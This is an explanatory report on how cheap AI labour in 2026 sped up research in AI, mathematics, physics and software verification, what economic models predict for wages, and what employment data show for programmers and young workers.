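Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its review of Anthropic's risk report, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also thought that Anthropic's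 public report understated how much its progress was speeding up.

According to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that it might soon. METR also found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is compatible with what Anthropic and OpenAI say about code review and compute, because a bottleneck can limit acceleration without preventing it.

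Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. But coding agents might have made research about twice as fast only once, rather than each better model making the next one arrive sooner. The two possibilities would look much the same in the data so far, which cover a single year of faster progress and have an uncertainty range that starts at 1.3. If the acceleration is compounding, METR should find a clearly higher figure when it next measures Anthropic's progress against the same baseline.

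## How does cheap AI labour change research in other fields?

AI companies need chips to run experiments, so cheap AI labour speeds up only part of their research. Mathematicians need very little besides thinking, and other mathematicians or a computer program can check a proof without physical experiments. A biologist with a new idea about a disease, however, may need months of laboratory work to test it, and then years of trials to turn it into a treatment. Cheap AI labour should therefore change mathematics quickly and experimental science much more slowly, which is roughly what happened in 2026.

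### Mathematics

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. By early December, people and AI models had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992 and 2025. The earlier record for a full year was four, so problems were falling at about 16 times the record pace. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models.

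Such counts can include old solutions that someone has only just noticed. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. Old solutions probably don't explain much of djbinder's count, because experts are unlikely to overlook a solution to a much-discussed problem. djbinder also checked whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

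The results were also cheap. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which it made progress. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $11,000 would pay for only about nine days of a researcher's work. OpenAI put the cost of ten results it announced in August at about $2,000 in tokens, or $200 each, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

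Some of this work overlaps, as we would expect from Trammell's argument about parallel research. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem in computer science, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, published the next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that the techniques looked similar to him, although Anthropic's proof gave a slightly stronger result.

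### How one algorithm was found

Another result from the same day shows how people and a model can divide the work. Suppose a company wants to connect a group of towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects all the towns is a minimum spanning tree. A simple way to find it is to go through the links from cheapest to most expensive, adding each one that joins two groups of towns not yet connected to each other.

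Sorting takes somewhat longer than reading the list. Computer scientists wanted to know whether an algorithm could find the tree in linear time, that is, time proportional to the size of the network. In the 1990s they found one that does so by making random choices. The best known algorithm without random choices was slower by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network anyone could build. Removing that factor remained an open problem for decades, and Aaronson notes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent roughly two years on it.

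Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) removed it in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They credit the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, which they ran at high effort settings "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then checked the argument carefully, and afterwards simplified and clarified it. Before the end of the month, Gholami and Hajiaghayi (2026) cited the result in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path and Minimum Cut, Almost* as one of the building blocks for a faster way to find the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two.

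The model benefited because people had already stated the question precisely and agreed on its importance, and because the authors were experts who could tell whether the answer was right. The new algorithm probably won't save much computing, since the old factor was already so small. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) likewise knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but he expects some to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas well enough to apply them elsewhere.

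### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematicians can leave part of the checking to Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the October results. One of these results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, has a 199-page paper. A reader who trusts Lean needs to check only that the formal statement, which is nine lines long according to Leech and colleagues, expresses the intended theorem. Results without a Lean proof need more careful checking. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within four days of the release.

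Lean can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone see why. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In messages that appeared on Aaronson's blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, she described the paper as impossible to read without AI help. When she asked Astra what one part of the construction achieved, Astra had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer.

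Some of the proofs apply recent human ideas to unexpected problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Someone who had read Sauer's papers might never have worked on either problem. Cheap AI labour can try an obscure method on thousands of problems, which would be a poor use of any mathematician's time.

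### Physics calculations and software proofs

Theoretical physicists also work mostly at a desk, but they do a good deal of other work before they calculate. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, all with answers that a program could check. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring speciality considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra, with web search but no hints, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. At $150 an hour, a day of human work costs at least 400 times as much.

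One problem concerned black holes in a four-dimensional model of space and time. The agent had to find a paper that solved a similar problem in five dimensions, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them. An author of the original paper took about a day to do this. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern agents, only a few other experts could have done it, and that they would have needed several days.

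The agents had to adapt known methods to new cases, which Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" research. Before such work can begin, physicists must construct a theory, choose a question about it and turn that question into a calculation. Agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by themselves, despite their success in mathematics. One likely reason is that a famous mathematical conjecture is already a precise question that a proof would settle. A new physical theory has to agree with experiments, and physicists may disagree about which questions it should answer.

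Checking can be difficult even when the answer is a single number. Graders first marked several of Astra's correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts regrade other physics tests and found faults in those too. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on published physics research, adds that a correct number doesn't establish a valid argument. Some models in that test still left out steps of the reasoning.

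Formal verification is a better way to check software. Computer scientists write down a property the program should have, such as never reading memory it shouldn't, and prove mathematically that the property always holds. This used to be too expensive for almost everyone. Researchers needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries came from a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Such testing can miss an input that causes a crash, whereas the proofs cover every input up to a set size. They show, for example, that a test program built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any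 of those inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and had to fix some of them before it could complete the proofs.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports proofs that average about 1.5 million lines per library. No person could read that much, but nobody has to, because a program checks the proofs. The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates the AI's achievement, since the seL4 proof shows that the system does what its specification requires, and a program can be free of memory errors and still do the wrong thing. But few software projects could have afforded to prove even the absence of memory errors by hand.

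A proof is only as useful as the property someone chose to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 turned some of Anthropic's code into formal mathematics and produced 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but say this doesn't establish that the code is correct. Someone still has to specify the correct behaviour and which assumptions the proof may make. Tolmach and Klaus have a commercial interest in this argument, since their company sells this kind of expertise, but the October proofs have the same limitation, because Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means.

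### Experiments still take time

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a report based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that agents have made scientific ideas abundant while testing them remains slow and costly. In one example, Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, scarring that can lead to fatal cirrhosis. He chose two candidates from his own expertise and reading, and Google DeepMind's agent Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and encouraged liver cells to regrow.

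This is encouraging but weak evidence that the agent chooses better than an expert. If two of the five drugs work, Co-Scientist's three would include both 30% of the time by luck alone. The agent's developer also chose which success to report. And a drug that works on cells may fail in patients. Doctors already know a lot about the safety of existing drugs, which saves some time, but a trial still has to follow patients long enough to see whether their livers improve.

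Better ideas can save more money than cheaper ones. Suppose it costs $2,000 of an expert's time to choose a drug and $20,000 to test it in the laboratory, and one drug in ten works. Each success then costs $220,000 on average. If an agent chooses the drugs for free but only as well as the expert, the cost falls to $200,000. If its choices work twice as often, the cost falls to $100,000. Agents could therefore make laboratories much more productive without speeding up experiments, but only if their ideas are better than scientists' own.

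Time is harder to save. If a test takes six weeks and each choice depends on the previous result, ten rounds take more than a year however fast the agent is. Running tests side by side would help, but many scientists already struggle to get enough time in facilities. Automated laboratories could ease some of that shortage, but Google DeepMind warns that they are expensive, suit only some fields and can't make cells grow faster. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of these laboratories.

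José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés gave Co-Scientist the problem. Within two days it returned five possible explanations and ranked the team's hypothesis first. Penadés recognised the right one immediately because his team had already done the work. A team without those results would have had five explanations to test, though the suggestion might still have saved it years of following other leads.

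### Too many papers and too few referees

Cheap AI labour adds to the work of journal referees, the researchers who read submitted papers and advise on whether to publish them, usually without pay. *Flooded Zones Part 2* (dshr, 2026) compares the effect to a cyberattack that overwhelms a website with requests. AI has made papers and reviews so cheap to produce that submissions to an already overloaded system have risen sharply in number and fallen in quality.

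A large increase in bad submissions can lower a journal's quality even if its referees are as careful as before. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers a year, 200 of them good. Its referees accept 90% of the good papers and 10% of the bad ones, so the journal publishes 180 good papers and 80 bad ones. If it then receives another 2,000 bad papers a year, it publishes 280 bad papers and the same 180 good ones. The share of its published papers that are bad rises from 31% to 61%, and the referees have three times as many papers to read.

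Referees could use agents too. If this cut the share of bad papers they mistakenly accept from 10% to 2%, bad papers would fall to 24% of those accepted, even with the extra submissions. Google DeepMind recommends trying agents on objective parts of reviewing, such as finding errors, and notes that many reviewers already use AI secretly where the rules forbid it. The gain might not last, because authors can check their papers with the same agents and revise until the papers pass.

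Research funders have a similar problem with grant applications, because good writing no longer shows that an applicant has thought hard about the project. Some people suggest relying more on applicants' past work. That would be quick, but it favours established scientists over newcomers. The UK's Medical Research Council has gone back to interviewing shortlisted applicants, which takes more time.

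Good papers also take time to understand. Thang Luong, who leads Google DeepMind's work on an agent that writes and checks proofs, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI makes breakthroughs faster than people can review them. One of the October papers extends a classic result on equations from whole numbers to fractions. It is 62 pages long and depends on two other new papers from the same release, so following the whole argument means reading all three.

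Good questions may also run short. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, compares them to drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean. Anyone can invent unlimited open problems, such as asking for a very distant digit of pi, but very few would teach mathematicians anything. djbinder's list has 68 problems left, which would last about 13 months at the recent pace, though the remaining ones are probably harder. Mathematicians often find new questions by studying how someone answered the old ones, so they could find fewer as more proofs go unread.

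## What would very cheap AI labour do to wages in theory?

In theory, cheap AI labour can push wages down or up. It lowers pay for work that AI can do, but it can also increase demand for the product and make the work that only people can do more valuable. The effect on wages depends mostly on how much work remains for people and how quickly companies build the machines to do the other work.

### The ceiling on pay

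If an agent and a person do a task equally well, nobody will pay the person more than the agent costs. In the earlier programming example, an agent finishes the task for an average of $180. A programmer who needs four hours can therefore charge at most $45 an hour, instead of $150. If compute became free, the limit would be $25 an hour.

The ceiling applies to the task, so a programmer who can do something the agent can't may still earn $150 an hour for doing it. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), used this distinction to explain how machines could raise wages for a long time and then lower them. He assumes that:

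- Jobs complement each other, so better work in one makes the others more valuable.
- Within any single job, a machine can replace a person.
- People's advantage over machines varies between jobs, and machines take over the jobs where it is smallest first.
- Computers keep getting cheaper, and companies can build as many as they want, while the human population grows slowly.
- Competition sets a worker's pay at the value of what one more worker adds.

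At any time, then, a person and a machine are equally good value in some borderline job. If a person in that job does as much as two machines, and a machine costs $20 an hour, the wage is $40 an hour. If machines later fall to $10 and spread to jobs where a person does as much as five of them, the wage rises to $50. But if a person is worth at most six machines in any job, the wage can't exceed $30 once machines cost $5. From then on, the wage falls as fast as the price of machines. Wages can keep rising only if machines always leave some jobs where people's advantage is larger still, and if that advantage grows faster than the price of machines falls.

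In Hanson's simplest model, economic growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year once machines replace people, assuming computer prices halve every two years. Wages could fall below what a person needs to live on, though people who owned a share of the machines could still become richer. Wages could instead keep rising if customers insisted on some services from people, perhaps as a mark of status. Hanson didn't consider new kinds of jobs.

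### When cheaper software means more work

Lower prices can protect jobs even as each product takes less human work. Suppose agents halve the price of software and reduce the human hours in each program by 60%. Customers would have to buy 2.5 times as much software to keep every programmer busy, because 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.

The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly customers respond to prices. If it is constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^ε. With each unit sold taking 40% as many human hours as before, total human hours are multiplied by 0.4 × 2^ε, so they rise only if ε is greater than ln 2.5/ln 2, or about 1.3.

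| Price elasticity of demand | Software sold | Total human hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | down 43% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | down 20% |
| 1.32 | 2.5 times as much | unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times as much | up 60% |

The threshold is higher if the price falls less. If software became only a quarter cheaper, because agents were expensive or companies kept the savings, the elasticity would have to exceed 3.2. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) similarly argues that workers should fear AI that is only slightly better than they are, since it could take their jobs without making anything much cheaper.

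Demand for food didn't grow nearly enough to save most farm jobs. Farming employed 80 to 90% of American workers in the 18th century and employs less than 2% today. Demand for software is probably more elastic, because companies have many uses for it that they couldn't previously afford. But if agents eventually reduced the human hours per program by 99%, customers would have to buy a hundred times as much software to keep the same number of programmers employed.

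### Pay for the tasks that remain

American workers now earn about 25 times as much in real terms as in the late 18th century, because people who left farming found other work that machines couldn't do. Economists often study automation with a task model developed by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. When a machine takes over a task, it displaces the people who did it, which lowers wages. It also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks people still do, and new tasks may appear.

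Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a version of this model to study what happens when few human tasks remain. They assume that tasks are complements, and that a unit of capital does as much as a worker in any task it can do at all. Let K be the number of these units, L the number of workers, and Φ (phi) the share of tasks that machines can do. Workers earn more than machines as long as

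K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

Each automated task therefore has more machines than each human task has workers. The table applies their formulas to an economy with ten machines per worker and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. Output and wages both equal 1 when machines can't do any of the tasks.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
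| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

Wages rise until machines can do about 70% of the tasks. Until then, machine output is plentiful but worth little without human work, so human labour is scarce. After that, wages fall because too many workers compete for the remaining tasks. Once machines can do 91% of the tasks, some workers have to go back to doing the same tasks as machines, and all workers earn what a machine earns for its owner.

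Pay for the last human tasks can therefore be very high or very low. If humans still do 5% of tasks, a worker earns more than a machine only if the economy has more than 19 machines per worker. If humans do 1%, the economy needs more than 99 machines per worker.

### Automation against investment

Investors can build more machines, which raises wages as long as machines can't do everything. Wages then depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases, two of which end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can.

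| Scenario | Progress in automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do every task by year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Machines can do every task by year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

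With AGI, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat, so labour's share of income approaches zero. Korinek and Suh took the 5- and 20-year timelines from a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so the timelines are illustrations rather than forecasts. Wages could also take much longer than nine years to recover after a burst of automation. In the main model of Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017), wages fall when robots arrive and eventually rise again, but the recovery "can easily take generations".

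Different assumptions can reverse these results. If automated research keeps raising productivity, wages can grow even after machines have taken over most work. But if production also needs a fixed resource such as minerals, and its owners receive 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

A society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest. In the 20-year scenario, a government could keep wages growing by slowing automation from year 14, but the economy would eventually produce only a small fraction of its potential output.

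Average wages also hide differences between workers. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers have different skills, a shrinking group that can still do the hardest tasks earns more and more, while everyone else earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. Workers with the most training can lose the most when machines can do the work they trained for.

### Weak links

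The economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if machines could do one set of tasks in unlimited amounts for free. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises by a factor of

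(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so with σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work accounts for a third of the economy. With their preferred σ of 0.3, making all of it free would raise output by about 19%.

Weak links limit growth, but they can be good for workers. When machines do something almost for free, people spend little on it and more on what is still expensive. AI Frontiers notes that computers are everywhere, yet business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at about 4% of GDP. If people keep doing some essential tasks while machines improve without limit at everything else, almost all income eventually goes to workers.

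Jones and Tonetti get this result when 3% of tasks can never be automated. If machines can eventually do everything, all income goes to the owners of capital. In an intermediate case, where the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share of income stays at about 36%, near its current level. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, economic growth looks almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so it would be hard to tell from growth figures which case we were in.

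The small gains depend heavily on σ. If σ were 0.75, free cognitive work would more than triple output. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks different views about weak links explain most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers about growth. Jones and Tonetti's forecasts also rely on estimates of past automation they got by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement".

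The 19% figure also leaves out what displaced workers do next. If they took other jobs, output would rise further, but they would compete with the people already in those jobs. An accountant who retrains as an electrician may earn less than electricians do now.

### If AI can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, given enough compute, and that compute grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work grows too, so AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

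If AI can do a worker's job, the worker's pay can't exceed the value of the compute needed to replace them. If replacing an electrician takes ten chips, and each chip could earn $2 an hour elsewhere, the electrician earns at most $20 an hour. This limit applies even to work that people still do, because companies would automate that work if wages rose above the limit. As compute grows and the number of people doesn't, labour's share of income approaches zero.

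Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be no lower than before AI. A representative group of workers could set up their own economy without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market their work must be worth at least that much.

This guarantee holds in Restrepo's model because labour is the only input before AI. A real group of workers would also need land, power stations and factories, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if resources are scarce, but expects AI to help increase their supply. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages also never end up below what they would be without machines, but they can fall far below today's level.

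Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks scarce resources will matter most in the long run. Suppose landowners receive 10% of output, and the workforce (including AI) and the capital stock both grow a thousandfold. In the standard model he uses, wages fall by half unless better technology doubles productivity. AI research could easily deliver such gains for a while, but technology can't improve forever.

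Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below what people needed to survive for long, because people starved and the shortage of workers raised pay again. AI workers need only hardware and energy, so they could keep wages below that level. Barnett guesses a one in three chance that wages will fall that low within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. People could still live well on income from investments or the government.

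Wages can be high even when labour's share of output is low. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* considers economies that can run without people but in which people still make machines somewhat more productive. In a simple case, output is K + √(KL), where K is capital and L is labour. With one worker and 100 units of capital, output is 110 and the wage is 5. With 10,000 units, output is 10,100 and the wage is 50. The wage rises tenfold while the labour share falls from 4.5% to 0.5%.

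Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) makes a similar calculation for the whole economy. It assumes that without AI, the economy would grow 2% a year and the labour share would be 60%. If AI raised growth to 10%, the labour share could fall to 28% after ten years and workers' total income would still match what it would have been without AI. With growth of 5%, the share could fall only to about 45%. Workers in particular occupations could still suffer large losses in either case.

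### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living

Some economists reply that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, the same compute can't do two jobs at once, so it makes sense to use it where it is most valuable and leave the rest to people. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion), the economist Noah Smith gives the example of a unit of compute that could provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. Companies will use the compute for engineering, and the human doctor will keep the job.

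The doctor's pay depends on compute staying that valuable. Suppose companies build so much compute that one more unit is worth only $50 in any other use. Competition then lowers the price of an AI appointment to about $50. The human appointment is a fifth as good, so it sells for about $10. The doctor still has a comparative advantage in medicine but can't live on that income. If the law set a minimum wage above $10 an hour, the doctor might have no job.

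Noah Smith argues that compute will never lose its value, because more AI makes society richer and so increases demand for AI. That is plausible for the total value of what AI does, but wages depend on the value of one more unit of compute. In Restrepo's model, that value falls as compute becomes plentiful and then levels off.

Noah Smith agrees that good pay isn't guaranteed. His argument holds only if something limits AI but not people. A shortage of chips would do that, but a shortage of energy or land wouldn't, because people need those too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet their numbers collapsed once people had better uses for the land and labour that horses required.

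### How scarce chips could hold up wages

While chips are scarce, the wage ceiling depends on what else the chips could do. In the earlier example, the chips that ran an agent for an hour could have run an experiment worth $20. If a person does as much in that hour as the agent, a company would pay the person up to $20 to keep the chips on the experiment.

Korinek and Suh model what happens when AI suddenly becomes able to do a group of tasks but the chips to run it haven't been built yet. People keep doing the tasks at first. As companies add chips, wages fall because displaced workers crowd into other jobs. Once chips do all of the newly automated tasks, wages start to rise again, because adding chips then makes the output of those tasks cheaper without displacing more workers.

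Restrepo similarly finds that workers' pay changes gradually when chips are the main limit. If chips are plentiful and AI's abilities are the limit, pay can drop suddenly. People with a skill that AI lacks may earn a large premium until AI can do the last task that requires it, and then lose the premium all at once.

The shortage of computing power could last a long time if AI needed as much computing as a human brain. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers. Even at the low end, 8 billion brains would do about 80,000 times as much computing as all those computers. But an AI may need far less computing than a brain to replace someone at a particular job, and the world's supply of chips is growing quickly. Scarcity makes chips very profitable, which encourages companies to build more. Korinek and Suh expect those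 extra profits to disappear eventually, though the adjustment may be slow.

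## What has happened to jobs in programming and research?

By late 2026, agents were able to do much of a junior programmer's work, but programmers had not lost their jobs in large numbers. In the United States, programming jobs were growing much more slowly than before, and companies were hiring fewer people at the start of their careers. Experienced programmers had mostly kept their jobs and pay. Economists agree more about this pattern than its cause, because technology companies had other reasons to cut back after 2022.

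### Programmers' jobs and pay

Official statistics don't give a single clear count of programmers. The US "information" sector lost 109,000 jobs in the year to November and is back to its 2015 size, according to Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026). But that sector includes film studios and phone companies, and leaves out many programmers. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) finds that about 40% of American coders work in computer systems design, an industry made up largely of software contractors. Statisticians count that industry separately from the information sector.

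That industry had 2.37 million employees in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Computer Systems Design and Related Services* (2026). Seasonally adjusted employment in July was 1.2% lower than a year earlier, and nearly all of the fall came before March. The Bureau's *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* (2026), a broader annual count that includes the self-employed, rose by about 145,000 between 2021 and 2023. By 2025 it had fallen by about 44,000, less than a third of that gain.

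Lemire (2026, *The data does not show mass unemployment*) points out that software developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay was slightly higher, at about $148,000. Yet Rogelberg (2025, *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted to its lowest*) reported that the number of computer programmers had fallen to its lowest since 1980. Both can be true because the official category of "computer programmer" is narrow. In 2022, the US had nearly five times as many "software developers", a category that covers much of what most people would call programming.

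Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, combine these and other jobs that require a lot of coding. To separate a slump in the industry from a slump in the occupation, they ask how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of coders. If an industry with 1,000 workers, 100 of them coders, shrinks to 900 workers, we would expect 90 coders to remain. If only 80 remain, something has reduced demand for coders in particular.

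By this method, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, leaving roughly 9% fewer coders after three years than there would otherwise have been. The number of coders still rose, because it had been growing at just under 5% a year before ChatGPT, according to The Decoder. Crane and Soto think AI is having a measurable effect, but their method can't separate it from anything else that affected coders at the same time.

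Vacancies have partly recovered. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that US software listings are up 15%, led by senior and AI-related jobs, while employment of young developers has fallen by 20%. In December, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do*, reported that postings for beginner developers had fallen 27% in four years, while senior developers' pay had jumped. Software postings on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022, so almost any later year would look bad by comparison, but that wouldn't explain why beginners have done so much worse than seniors.

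Unemployment figures show a similar divide. CBINEWS's *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026), citing the trade association CompTIA, puts unemployment in US technology occupations at 2.8% in July, when the national rate was 4.3%. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026), an Associated Press report, puts the rate for recent computer science and computer engineering graduates at about 7.1%. Official statistics assign unemployed people to an occupation by their last job, so the 2.8% excludes graduates who have never worked as programmers.

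### The youngest workers

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used data from the payroll company ADP to track employment by age and by how much of an occupation's work AI could in principle do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations more exposed to AI fell 16% relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for changes that affected everyone at the same firm. They found no such fall among experienced workers.

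Their August update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses a simpler measure, by which the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell about 11% in exposed occupations and rose about 10% in the others. Starting from 100, employment in the exposed occupations fell to 89, which is 19% below the 110 it would have reached if it had grown as fast as in the others. So more than 40% of the gap comes from growth in the other occupations.

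Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing the ones they had. Base pay hardly changed. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and it was flat or rising where they use AI to help with their own work. Software developers follow the overall pattern. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* shows large employment declines for developers aged 22 to 25, modest ones for the next-youngest groups and growth for everyone older.

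Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at using knowledge that is already written down. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that depend on textbook knowledge, while it has risen among experienced workers in occupations that depend on practice. This would explain why a graduate who knows the standard algorithms is easier to replace than an engineer who remembers why the payment system broke last year.

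They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Their sample is large but not representative. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the version used for the dashboard covers 4.6 million workers at 25,000 firms and leaves out any firm that opened or closed during the five years. The dashboard would therefore miss it if new companies were hiring the juniors that older ones no longer want, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap when they include such firms.

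### Firms that adopt AI

Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum compared firms that use AI with firms that don't, following about 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms through their online résumés. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to bring generative AI into the business. Junior employment fell sharply at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment barely changed. The drop was mostly in the occupations most exposed to AI. Adopters also increasingly left tasks that AI can do out of their advertisements for junior jobs.

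A firm that hires AI specialists may be changing in many other ways, so the differences in this comparison could come from a wider reorganisation rather than from AI. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), economists at Denmark's central bank, tried to address this by comparing each firm with its own earlier growth. They identified Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 and tracked their monthly wage payments. Two years later, adopters' wage payments had fallen behind their previous path by 6% more than non-adopters' had, and by late 2025 the difference was 11%.

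Again, the firms reduced employment by hiring less rather than laying people off, without affecting wages. Employment in exposed occupations fell to 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers. These firms employ too few people to affect the national total, and adoption accounted for only about a quarter of the jobs lost in AI-exposed industries. The method is better than a simple comparison of firms, but it would still exaggerate the effect if adopters had been growing unusually fast and would have slowed down anyway.

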